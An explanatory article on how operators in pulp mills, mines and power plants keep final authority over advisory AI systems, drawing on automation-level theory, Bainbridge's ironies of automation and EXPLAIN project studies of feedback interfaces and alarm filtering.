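# Keeping Domain Experts in Control of AI Decisions in Regulated Industry

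## Who decides when an AI system advises an expert

Power plants, refineries, pulp mills and drug factories run largely on automatic control, while operators and engineers watch the process, adjust it and answer for the result. AI systems mostly advise these people by forecasting quality, flagging anomalies, estimating properties that no sensor can measure continuously, and predicting when a pump will fail. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021), a paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, mainly at the research laboratories of the equipment maker ABB, observes that machine learning in these plants highlights information or recommends a step but seldom acts on the process directly, and that a person remains responsible for the decision.

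One such decision arises in a pulp mill, where wood chips cook in a vessel called a digester until enough lignin, the substance that binds the fibers, has dissolved. The Kappa value measures how much lignin remains. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues worked with operators at two Swedish mills and took 30 as the ideal Kappa, with an acceptable range of 27 to 32. If Kappa is now 30, and an AI system forecasts 34 in four hours and recommends a higher cooking temperature, the operator can accept the new setting, choose a smaller increase, or leave the temperature alone.

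This operator is a *domain expert*, a person with trained knowledge of the process the AI advises on, who need not know machine learning. The software is a *decision support system*, which predicts, warns or recommends while a person decides what to do. *Final decision authority* is the right, and the practical ability, to settle what happens after the AI has given its output. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that control is meaningful only if people understand how the system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively, and their changed decisions take effect. Operators can easily lose the practical ability while keeping the right, for example when the controller overwrites their manual setting ten minutes later, or when they have forty seconds to judge a forecast built from several hundred signals.

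People discussing "human control" often conflate three powers, which this operator may or may not have. The first is to decide the case at hand through an *override*, which means rejecting, replacing, reversing or stopping an AI recommendation or action. An override does not change the software, so if the same pattern of signals returns on the night shift, the system will make the same recommendation. The second is to correct the system, which requires a *feedback interface*, the part through which an expert reports that a prediction or explanation is wrong, and why. The third is to change how the system behaves in future through a *model modification*, a lasting change made by retraining, adding a rule or editing a parameter.

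A plant can grant any of these without the others. Operators may file corrections that nobody uses for retraining, and a vendor may retrain the model every quarter without consulting them. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that experts keep control only if they have tools both to give feedback and to modify the system. The industrial research project EXPLAIN tried to connect feedback to retraining. ITEA's *An explainable, interactive approach to machine learning* describes a plan in which domain experts first inspect the trained model's reasoning for misleading biases, and end users then see explanations of its output and give feedback that triggers further training. Training in which a person corrects the model's reasons as well as its answers is called *explanatory interactive learning*. The pulp producer Södra, which took part for three years, reports that the resulting system can predict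 what will happen in the cooking process. Connecting feedback to retraining also makes a mistaken correction more serious than a mistaken override, which spoils some pulp, because the correction changes the advice that every other shift receives once it is in the model.

To judge the forecast of 34, the operator needs some explanation of what it is based on. A *feature importance explanation* shows how much each input, such as the alkali charge or chip moisture, contributed to the prediction. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For example, the forecast would have stayed below 32 if the temperature had been two degrees higher. The counterfactual is closer to what operators want to know. Zhang and colleagues found that in unstable periods operators have to work out whether Kappa will stay in range and what to adjust if it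 won't. But a counterfactual describes how the model behaves, and a change that alters the prediction may not have the same effect on the actual pulp.

Operators check in their own way, by plotting related variables for up to the past eight hours. If that doesn't reveal the cause, they search weeks, months or even a year back for a similar episode and look at what worked then. Kotriwala and colleagues note that many researchers therefore see explanation as a dialogue that leads to *shared understanding*. Here, the term means that the expert's picture of the situation, the goal and each side's limits is compatible enough for the task with the one built into the system.

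### Approval, veto and the levels of automation

Engineers have long described the division of work between person and computer as a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does the work of deciding. Over the next few levels, the computer moves from working out options to suggesting one. At level five it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. From level seven upward it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs the human afterward.

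*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, applies the scale separately to four functions, because a single number cannot describe a whole system: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The pulp mill's system is highly automated in acquiring and analyzing information, but it only suggests an action and leaves the operator to carry it out.

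The step from level five to level six matters most for final decision authority because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the recommendation arrives while the operator is on the phone about a leaking valve. The temperature stays where it is if the system needs approval, which human factors researchers call management by consent, but rises if the operator only has a veto, which they call management by exception. Neither default is inherently safe, since leaving the temperature alone lets Kappa drift to 34 if the forecast is right. But a veto puts the burden on the person who objects, who has to notice the proposal, judge it and act before a deadline. Evidence is thin at first, and waiting for more leaves little time to act.

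People can approve what they have not understood. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios, and studied how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about what the automation proposed. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, go further and class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, alongside watching for a critical event, so on their view an operator who does only this is already at some distance from the process.

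A single scale also implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman (2020) disputes this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, putting automation and human control on separate axes and asking designers to aim high on both. In the mill, software could update the forecast every minute and prepare each setting change, while the operator could still inspect, alter and undo all of it. Jamieson and Skraaning make a more basic objection. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, they report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting how people and automation perform. The levels are still useful for stating who acts and when, but a plant manager should not expect to predict from "level five" how well the operators will do.

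### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that final decision authority can exist in name only predates machine learning in control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about process industries, addresses designers who think the operator is unreliable and want to eliminate the role. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including the hardest job in the plant, taking over when automatic control fails.

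Automation also removes the practice that prepares people for that job. An experienced operator can bring a process variable smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

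An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the plant. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in a hurry has not had that time. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

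Bainbridge also doubted that operators could monitor automated systems well. Vigilance studies going back to the 1940s and 1950s had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, operators must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the computer was installed on the grounds that it decides better than they do.

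Much of this also applies to a system that only advises. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions, and gets no practice in thinking. She also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. She concluded that if operators must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

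Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and it is strongest where operators rarely act. Someone who adjusts a digester several times a shift stays in practice, and she granted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. She proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period each shift or, failing that, use a simulator. By her reasoning, the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training. The pattern she described has not gone away. Kotriwala and colleagues, 38 years later, pointed to plants that run with high autonomy in stable production but offer operators very little support during start-up, shutdown and upsets.

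A person in this position can err through *overreliance*, following the AI when it is wrong, or *underreliance*, rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias* can lead to overreliance. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as favoring recommendations from automated systems and ignoring those from other sources. In the pulp mill, it would mean raising the temperature because of the forecast even though a laboratory sample and an experienced colleague both contradict it. Other causes of overreliance listed in the paper include confirmation bias, in which people favor information that fits what they already believe, and trusting an explanation too much because it seems faithful to the model.

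Underreliance has a long history in process plants. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present on the night shift. Kotriwala and colleagues describe operators who lose confidence in model-predictive control, a technique that computes settings from a model of the plant, and turn it off. The researchers expect operators to do the same with unexplained machine learning. Turning off a system that has been giving bad advice is not an error, so a count of overrides alone is not enough to tell whether operators are relying on a system too little or too much.

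### How a running plant differs from an office

Requiring an expert's approval is simplest when the work can wait. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system on trial at four UK planning authorities that finds personal information in planning documents and proposes redactions. It commits nothing without an officer's approval, and an audit log records every step. In a controlled test, the median handling time was 35 seconds per document with the system and 65 seconds without it. A document stays unchanged while it waits for review, and the officer can check the page to see whether the system has correctly identified a name.

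*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg et al., 2025) describes process industries as plants that continuously turn one material into another. In pulp making, the effects of an adjustment typically take several hours to appear, which is why operators need a forecast. The delay also makes it hard to learn whether the operator or the forecast was right. If the forecast is that Kappa will drift from 30, and it stays at 30 after the operator raises the digester temperature, either the action prevented the drift or the forecast was wrong from the start. The record looks the same in both cases, so operাটors' feedback is ambiguous too. Plants still depend on that feedback because, as Hashmati and colleagues point out, labeled data with enough variation to train an accurate model are hard to get.

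Process data also differ from the images and tables for which researchers developed most explanation methods. They are time series, often several hundred at once. Several popular methods estimate an input's importance by varying it and measuring how the prediction changes. Kotriwala and colleagues warn that changing each point of a signal separately produces curves that are unrealistic or even infeasible in the plant, and that the effect on the explanation's reliability is unclear. The time available to read an explanation also depends on the job. A process engineer working on efficiency can study one at length, while an operator facing a short-term problem must respond quickly, often relying on experience of that particular plant.

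Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but some processes are too complex or costly to stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilize them while they run.

### What regulation adds

Many of these plants are safety-critical, which under the definition Bach and colleagues use means that a failure may kill or seriously injure people, or seriously harm property or the environment. Regulations therefore impose duties, four of which affect who decides.

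The law or the company's license often makes a particular person responsible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, licenses reactor operators individually. Kotriwala and colleagues note that domain experts in process plants are responsible for compliance with industry standards and must be able to justify their decisions. Citing a model's recommendation will rarely be enough to justify a decision.

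Permits and other limits restrict what both the person and the software can choose. A pulp mill in the European Union operates under an environmental permit that limits its emissions, so a temperature that would bring Kappa back to 30 may still be unacceptable because of its effects elsewhere in the mill. A model trained only to predict Kappa does not account for that limit unless someone adds it.

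Records let people inspect a decision later. A useful record of an AI recommendation would include the forecast, the model version that produced it, what the operator did and why. In the European Union, the AI Act also requires *human oversight* of high-risk systems, which means they must be made and used so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them.

The last duty is to get approval before changing equipment or procedures. US workplace safety rules require plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to process technology, equipment and operating procedures. *Change control* is the general name for a procedure by which a company proposes, assesses, tests, approves and records a change to a validated system. A system is in a *validated state* when documents show that it does what it is approved to do, and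 drug manufacturers must keep their production systems in this state. Where these rules cover the AI, an operator can reject a recommendation in seconds, but the company can't change the model to prevent that recommendation from recurring until it has assessed, tested and signed off on the change.

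## A pulp mill and a copper mine: operators design the feedback interface

Before a company can change a model on its operators' advice, the operators need a way to give that advice. The EXPLAIN project, which ran from May 2022 to April 2025, tried to build one. Its 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on eight industrial uses of AI, including pulp cooking, copper processing, power generation and circuit board inspection. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the project's guidebook to the lessons its partners learned, describes three stages at which experts take part. The first is explanatory training, in which process specialists work with machine learning engineers while the model is still learning. The specialists see an explanation with each output and give corrections. In the second stage, experts review the trained model's explanations, and in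 the third, operators validate the model interactively and give feedback in the running plant. These last two stages match the plan that ITEA describes. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so a correction may not take effect until after the operator's shift has ended.

Researchers from ABB and several universities studied what operators would need for this third stage at two Swedish companies. At the pulp producer Södra, the task was to forecast Kappa. Operators control Kappa mainly through the H-factor, a single number that combines cooking time and temperature, according to *Improving Artificial Intelligence Through User Feedback in eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Systems* (Hashmati and Wärnberg, 2024), a master's thesis written with ABB. A change to the H-factor takes five to six hours to show in the pulp. Operators make few changes because a badly chosen value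 could go unnoticed for most of a shift. They estimate the effect in their heads from earlier adjustments, and allow for chips that are wetter or drier than usual.

At the mining company Boliden, the task was to forecast copper concentration in flotation. The plant mixes ground ore with water and chemical reagents and blows air through the mixture. Copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise as froth. This process also responds to adjustments with a delay, and small changes in settings can noticeably affect efficiency and profit.

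### What operators made of the first screen

The researchers tested a first dashboard with eight flotation operators and six pulp operators. For safety reasons, they held the sessions away from the control room. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews, and *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how well the test methods worked.

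The forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that predicts several steps ahead from many signals and also produces a weight for each input. The researchers trained a separate model for each plant on that plant's historical data. The dashboard had four views: the forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts, a feature importance chart, and the curves of all the sensors. Operators could use a mouse to choose a time period and look through the sensors. Neither paper describes a way for operators to comment on a forecast.

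Most operators at both sites did not understand the feature importance chart at first glance. Those who knew little about AI often thought a high score meant that a sensor would raise or lower the result. Pulp operators then wondered why Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. The recent value of a slow process is usually a good guide to the next one, but it doesn't help an operator decide what to adjust. At the mine, the chart also listed inputs that exist only inside the model, such as an encoded day of the month. Some operators understood the chart but disagreed with its ranking of the sensors.

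The accuracy view confused some operators in a different way. Its quartiles showed how precise past forecasts had been, but these operators took them for the limits within which copper recovery or Kappa should stay.

Operators were also mistaken about what the model could do. Most thought it adjusted the important inputs by itself to get better results. A few thought it could act on the plant directly, by changing the reagents at the mine or the H-factor at the mill. It could do neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators were drawing on their experience with existing control functions, some of which do calculate and apply doses. This matters for final decision authority because operators who think the system will act may wait for it, or hold back a correction for fear of disturbing the process.

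Brorsson and colleagues tried to measure whether the explanations conveyed how the model reached its forecast. They covered an unseen forecast with paper, left the explanations visible, and asked operators to point to where the line would go. Only two operators at each plant used the explanations. The rest read the sensors they watch every day. All eight flotation operators struggled to find what they needed, and the researchers learned only through a series of follow-up questions that the screen left out sensors the operators normally rely on. The researchers also point out that an operator could do well on this test without understanding the model, because a correct prediction of the process will match an accurate forecast.

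According to the EXPLAIN Project guidebook, designers distinguish the forecasting model from the software that explains it, but operators often do not. The guidebook gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common this is. When an operator who doesn't distinguish them marks a forecast as wrong, developers cannot tell whether the number was off, the explanation chart ranked the wrong sensors, or both. A bad number may call for retraining the model, while a misleading chart may only need a different explanation method. The project partners recommend evaluating the model and the explanation separately, and a feedback form would have to ask about them separately too.

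### Looking for a past case that went better

The next pulp screen, designed by Zhang and colleagues, was based on the operators' habit of looking for a similar past episode. The operator sets a target range for Kappa, and the software finds the five cases most similar to the present one among those in the model's training data where Kappa fell within that range. When the operator clicks on a past case, the feature importance chart shows its weights beside those for the present case. Another panel overlays the sensor curves.

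These are counterfactual explanations only in a loose sense. A strict one would identify the smallest change in the inputs that would have brought Kappa back into range, whereas this screen showed whole episodes that had turned out well and left the operator to work out which difference mattered. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the approach is simple.

Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. On a seven-point scale, all five gave a six to the statement that they understood feature importance, and four gave a six for the counterfactuals. Four said that the two together best helped them understand why the model had made its forecast. For deciding what adjustment to make, three chose the counterfactuals and one chose both. The interviews differed slightly from the form responses and suggested that some operators relied mainly on comparing the present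 with the past.

The high scores for feature importance are hard to reconcile with the confusion over the first screen. The new chart was simpler, and a facilitator helped the operators through the opening questions. Operators were also rating their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than watching them misread a chart. Some sensor names in the prototype were also wrong. The team found this too late to fix it and told operators to treat the screen as a mock-up, so the problem-solving part of the test shows little about how operators would diagnose a real deviation.

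The operators wanted more context. They were dissatisfied when a past episode did not match current readings, and asked for details such as when it happened, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening in the plant. These objections were useful. Operators could enter a target range, pick an episode and select sensors on the screen, but the paper describes no way to tell the system that an episode was not comparable.

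According to the EXPLAIN Project guidebook, Boliden's dashboard also showed past cases, an uncertainty band around the forecast, and a list of models to choose from. Some operators understood the band better than others. They liked exploring different models but found the sensor overview more useful. Past cases helped them, though the display could be confusing because it laid old trends over current data.

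### Asking operators how they would answer back

Hashmati and colleagues began with how operators would want to talk to the system. They do not name the pulp mill where they worked, but they thank Andreas Darnell, a Södra employee and co-author of the studies above. They first interviewed five operators in the control room for 30 to 40 minutes each, asking how the operators give feedback to colleagues and how they would give it to a computer.

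The operators had already used an AI interface with a feedback feature, which the researchers call unsuccessful without saying why. Hashmati and Wärnberg write that their first sketches collected feedback in much the same way as the older system. Those sketches had sliders for rating the forecast and the explanation, and a box for free text. When operators later saw rating forms of this kind, they objected that rating brought them no direct benefit. One contrasted a more useful design with sending feedback "somewhere where you do not know where it ends up". The most likely reason for the failure is that the older interface asked for ratings and gave operators nothing in return, but this is an inference from how they responded to similar designs.

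In the interviews, operators said they would be willing to give feedback if it was quick, if they could see that the system used it, and if they trusted the AI to improve as a result. They were also motivated to help because they wanted a stable process and a good product at low cost, and one thought AI could take over some of the load in stressful or dangerous situations. Operators would lose interest if the AI was not useful or did not take their feedback into account.

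The operators wanted to address the system much as they would a colleague, briefly and directly, but without having to be tactful. One suggested that it reply with a counter-question or propose a different action. Another expected the two sides to "agree on a way forward", because it is often very hard to know whose idea is better. This is demanding, because the system would have to defend a recommendation but also drop it when the operator had the better reason. It also leaves open what happens when the two sides disagree. If operators are to keep final decision authority, they must be able to act without the system's agreement.

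#### The workshop

Before going back to the mill, the researchers held a session with four ABB designers. It produced 17 ideas, many of them playful, including a contest between operators and the AI to make the better forecast. The researchers then met six operators in pairs and gave them paper versions of possible screens, which they could change, add to or throw away. Most of these operators ran the bleaching step, which comes after cooking, but some had experience with both steps.

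Operators responded poorly to the playful ideas. Even one who admitted to being competitive thought a competitive scoreboard was unsuitable, because everyone was working toward the same goal. Operators preferred a collaborative version and liked the idea of statistics showing how the AI had improved. They debated the rating forms, and one argued that feedback will not last unless it helps operators run the process as well as helping the AI.

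The design that all three pairs liked was the *interactive prediction graph*. The researchers had brought it as a loose idea in words, and it took shape during the first session. The operator drags onto the forecast either a planned action, such as a change in the H-factor, or an outside influence that the model does not account for, such as moist chips. The forecast then updates, so a single gesture gives the model new information and shows the operator what might happen next.

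#### The prototype and its limits

The researchers turned this into a clickable prototype and tested it with three operators who had not taken part before. The operators joined remotely from the control room, for 45 minutes on average, and worked through tasks such as commenting that a forecast relied too much on two sensors. They were generally positive about the graph. "Today we guess a lot," one said, and with this they could test things and see where Kappa ended up. They were skeptical of collecting points. The final design gave operators four kinds of input:

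| What the operator enters | What the operator gets back | What developers get |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of forecasting model | A forecast from a model that may suit current conditions better, such as moist chips | A record of which models operators use and which they drop |
| An action or outside influence, dragged onto the graph | An updated forecast, and later a check on whether it was accurate | A label for what happened in the process, which most of the training data lack |
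| A tag marking the forecast as higher than, lower than or as expected | Nothing immediate | A quick judgment tied to a particular period |
| A comment, with the affected sensors dragged into it | A note that colleagues can read later alongside the forecast | A reason for the judgment |

The tag is similar to the rating forms that operators had doubted. Hashmati and colleagues accept that brief feedback is less informative, but they keep the tag because people need little motivation to use something that takes a second.

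Their first recommendation is that giving feedback should immediately teach operators something about the model, the process or their current situation. The other seven are to offer a choice of models, keep at least one form of feedback very quick, let operators drag in information instead of describing it, make written comments optional, show how feedback has improved the AI, avoid scores and rewards unless they are unobtrusive and opt-in, and display past feedback so that operators can compare their views.

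Two of these ideas need more testing than a clickable mock-up allows. The first is the graph itself. The design assumes a model that forecasts Kappa 90 minutes ahead, but the thesis gives the delay after an H-factor change as five to six hours. If both figures hold, the graph cannot show the full effect of the adjustment operators make most often. A model trained only to forecast could also show operators the opposite of what an adjustment would do. If operators usually raise the H-factor when they expect Kappa to come out too high, a raised H-factor will tend to go with high Kappa in the historical data, even though it lowers Kappa in the digester, and the model could learn that association.

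The second is the choice of models, which the researchers describe as a kind of natural selection in which operators gradually stop using inaccurate ones. But operators may also choose a model because it matches their own judgment. When results take hours to arrive and the operator has acted in the meantime, such models could easily be used more than accurate ones. Developers would need to compare the usage record with measured accuracy before retiring any model.

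The EXPLAIN Project guidebook notes that operators may label similar situations differently depending on their experience. It suggests giving more weight to feedback from experienced people, having experts review feedback, and sometimes accepting it only from qualified users. But in the same list, it also advises letting all relevant users give feedback. A plant can reconcile the two by letting everyone comment and restricting whose comments reach the training data, but it must then decide which operators can influence how the model behaves.

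### How much a handful of operators can show

Twelve operators contributed to the feedback design, and five tested the counterfactual screen. Groups of this size are good at exposing common faults. If a third of all operators would misread a chart, a random group of five has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affects one operator in ten, the chance falls to about 41 percent.

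Groups this small are poor at showing how common something is. Four of the five operators preferred the combined explanations, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 28 percent to more than 99 percent. That interval also assumes a random sample, and these operators all came from one plant and took part when they were available. It is reasonable to conclude that some operators misread feature importance as cause, or find ratings pointless, but much less reasonable to conclude that most operators in process plants want counterfactuals.

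Hashmati and colleagues also supplied most of the designs that operators chose from, which they recognize as a possible source of bias. A bigger limitation is that each evaluation was a single session, although they wanted an interface that people would keep using. They call for longer studies. They did not test whether operators' entries improved the forecasts.

### Does giving feedback build trust?

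Both Swedish teams expect feedback to build trust. In the 2024 interviews, operators said they wanted an easy way to give feedback and to know how it affected the model, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that meaningful feedback is crucial for trust. But these operators were discussing a feature they did not have in front of them, and experiments in which people actually gave feedback have been less encouraging.

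In 2020, researchers Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan reported that people who corrected a face detection system trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who did not. This held whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. They attributed this to people remembering errors better when they have spent time fixing them.

The same researchers returned to the question in July 2026 with *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which describes three experiments. In the first, 107 online workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a simulated face detector that was right 80 percent of the time. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong, and some also had to correct the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones around faces. The researchers told some participants that the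 system was learning from their answers, although it never changed, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make this believable.

The paper's reported tests do not fully support its abstract, which states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in this task. The difference in perceived accuracy between people who corrected boxes and those who only marked errors had a p-value of 0.050, which the researchers count as not significant, and trust did not differ significantly. People who corrected boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. The experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

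Telling people that the system was learning from them had no significant effect on any measure. This matters for the mill because Hashmati and colleagues recommend showing operators how the AI has improved. The result suggests that an announcement alone will not do much, and that operators would probably need to see better forecasts. An announcement could even backfire if the forecasts stay the same, since Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more frustrated when their feedback had no visible effect than when they could not give any.

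In the other two experiments, the system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classification and rated the words, and some also chose better words. Among 144 online workers, and again among 94 computer science students, the kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. People in all groups thought the system became more accurate from the first round to the last, although it did not.

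Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the tasks are. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting it feels like fixing the system's mistakes. Which words best identify a topic is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them feels more like teaching the system to think as you do. They admit they did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment. The text task also came with explanations, which could account for the difference just as well.

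The pulp mill would collect both kinds of feedback. Tagging a forecast as too high resembles correcting a box, because the laboratory will eventually measure Kappa. Judging that a forecast relies too much on two sensors, or dragging "moist chips" onto the graph, is closer to choosing words. If the researchers' hypothesis is right, the graph should damage trust less than the tags. This is still a guess, because the study's participants were not plant operators, had nothing at stake and had to give feedback, in sessions that lasted between 11 and 24 minutes on average.

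More trust is also not always desirable in a plant. Participants in the text experiments came to think better of a system that had not improved, and the same effect in a control room could lead to overreliance. An operator who has spent a month correcting a poor model has good reason to trust it less. A more useful test would compare operators who can give feedback with operators who cannot, and count how often each group follows good forecasts and rejects bad ones.

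## A power plant: turning operators' corrections into a changed model

The Swedish studies mostly went no further than the screen where operators enter feedback. At LEAG, a power company in eastern Germany, partners in the same project also built software that uses feedback to change what the system does next. They tried this on two systems. One flags anomalies for control room operators at the Boxberg plant, who can mark an alarm as right or wrong. The other forecasts electricity prices for dispatchers, who plan how much power the plants will produce. Dispatchers can object to the reasons behind a forecast. The fullest account of both systems is the EXPLAIN project's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the German partners' final report to their government funder.

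### How the dashboard raises an alarm

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, a case study of the dashboard by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes Boxberg as one of the largest power plants in Europe. LEAG exported about a terabyte of raw data from the archives of the plant's unit Q, including sensor readings, control settings and past alarms. ABB then built the dashboard around an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a small set of numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. An autoencoder trained on normal operation rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large gap between the actual and rebuilt curves signals an anomaly. The method suits a power plant because there are few labeled records of past faults to learn from.

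An autoencoder detects what is unusual, but much of what is unusual in a power plant is harmless. A start-up after a long outage, or a change of fuel, can produce readings that were rare in the network's training data. Without some way to correct the network, the dashboard could raise the same false alarm each time this happens.

To judge an alarm, operators need to know what set it off. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook shows a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. A feature importance chart shows which sensors the anomaly comes from. A counterfactual explanation plots the curve a signal would have followed in normal operation. The other three are similar past cases, related alarms from the plant's control system, and a short written description.

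### One mark, many alarms

ABB used a *Siamese neural network*, which learns how similar two cases are, to turn an operator's dismissal of one false alarm into a lasting change. It consists of two networks with identical weights. Each network turns one stretch of sensor data into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists measures how different the cases are. Engineers train it on pairs of cases so that cases of the same kind end up close together and cases of different kinds far apart.

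When an operator marks an alarm as wrong, the software stores the mark with the sensor data that triggered the alarm. When the autoencoder raises a new alarm, the Siamese network compares it with the marked cases. If its distance to one of them is below a set threshold, the software gives the new alarm the same mark and filters it out. This is called *label propagation*, and the guidebook calls the method "Spamfilter". The autoencoder need not change, but the filter still counts as a model modification as the term is used here, because it changes which alarms operators see in future.

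ABB studied Siamese networks because they can learn from a handful of labeled examples of each kind of alarm. A conventional classifier may need hundreds, which few operators have time to provide. LEAG's staff picked out representative plant states to speed up training.

The same property makes the filter risky. Suppose a worn temperature sensor on a pump bearing drifts slowly upward, and an operator correctly marks the resulting alarm as false. Months later, after a technician has replaced the sensor, the bearing starts to overheat. The temperature curve looks much the same, so the network places the two cases close together and the filter hides the second alarm. The filter has applied the operator's correct mark to a case with a different cause.

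A strict threshold lets most false alarms through, but loosening it hides more real faults. A high success rate can also be misleading. If 100 alarms in a year resemble the marked one and 98 of them are false, a filter that hides all 100 is right 98 percent of the time but hides both real faults.

A mistaken propagation is also hard to correct, because operators can't mark an alarm they never see. After an ordinary mistaken override, by contrast, the alarm will return and someone on another shift may judge it differently. A plant could limit the damage by keeping a list of hidden alarms, showing operators a random sample of them, and letting each mark expire after a few months or whenever someone repairs the equipment. The final report does not describe any such safeguards.

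*Using Siamese Neural Networks for the Open Set Recognition of Anomalies* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to the related task of open-set recognition, in which software assigns a case to a known type only if it is similar enough, and otherwise treats it as unknown. With this method, the filter would pass any alarm unlike the marked cases to the operator. This would protect against missing new kinds of fault, but not against missing the overheating bearing, which resembles a known type.

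The filter works on the dashboard's own alarms, so the control system's ordinary alarms should still sound. But the plant would lose the early warnings that the dashboard is there to provide.

### Five operators and a simulator

ABB held an evaluation workshop in September 2023 with five LEAG operators, from apprentices to long-serving staff. The operators found the dashboard helpful for narrowing down faults and particularly valued its clear explanations and visualizations. According to the guidebook, they wanted to open the dashboard when needed instead of having it always on view.

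They rated feature importance as the most helpful explanation, which is surprising because a similar chart caused confusion at the pulp mill and the copper mine. This is probably because an important input shows where to look during an anomaly, and the control room can send a field operator there. Most also found the counterfactual curve very helpful, because their current systems do not compare actual values with normal ones and they have to do it by hand. They liked past cases best when they came with logbook entries suggesting a solution.

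The operators insisted that AI should point out anomalies and not intervene in the plant by itself. The dashboard meets this condition in that it controls no equipment. The filter is a less clear case because software can also act by withholding an alert, which an operator who wants AI only to alert may not have considered. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's terms, the filter leaves the choice of action to the operator but automates part of the analysis that the choice depends on.

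After the workshop, the partners tested the dashboard with control room operators at LEAG's plant simulator. They describe the conditions as realistic and the dashboard as a secondary system that ran alongside the normal controls. Operators' comments led to several rounds of improvements. ITEA puts the anomaly detection prototype at technology readiness level 6 or above, and level 6 generally means that developers have demonstrated a technology in a relevant environment. One summary in the final report describes the prototypes as successfully integrated into LEAG's work processes, but the detailed account of the dashboard covers only simulator tests and a concept for installing it later in unit Q.

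There is even less evidence for the filter. The workshop assessed how useful operators found the detection and explanation of anomalies. The final report does not give the number of alarms they marked, the share of false alarms the filter removed, or the number of real faults it hid. A simulator would be a good place to collect these numbers, because the trainers know which faults they have put in. The report also claims that understandable explanations significantly increase trust and efficiency, but gives no figures for either.

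### Correcting the reasons for a price forecast

LEAG's second system forecasts day-ahead prices, which an auction sets for each period of the following day. Dispatchers use such forecasts to decide when to raise a plant's output and when to lower it. The consulting firm Eraneos combined past prices from the exchange with weather and electricity demand. It added school holidays and bridge days (working days between a public holiday and a weekend), weighting each German state by the size of its economy. The partners identified ten classes of model and developed eight further.

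A forecast of this kind is easier to check than an alarm because the auction result shows within a day whether the price was right. But a model can predict the right price for a bad reason, which the auction result won't reveal. If every cold spell in the training data fell in the school holidays, a model may predict high prices from the holidays and fail when a cold spell arrives in term time. Statisticians call the misleading input a confounder, and machine learning researchers often call it a shortcut.

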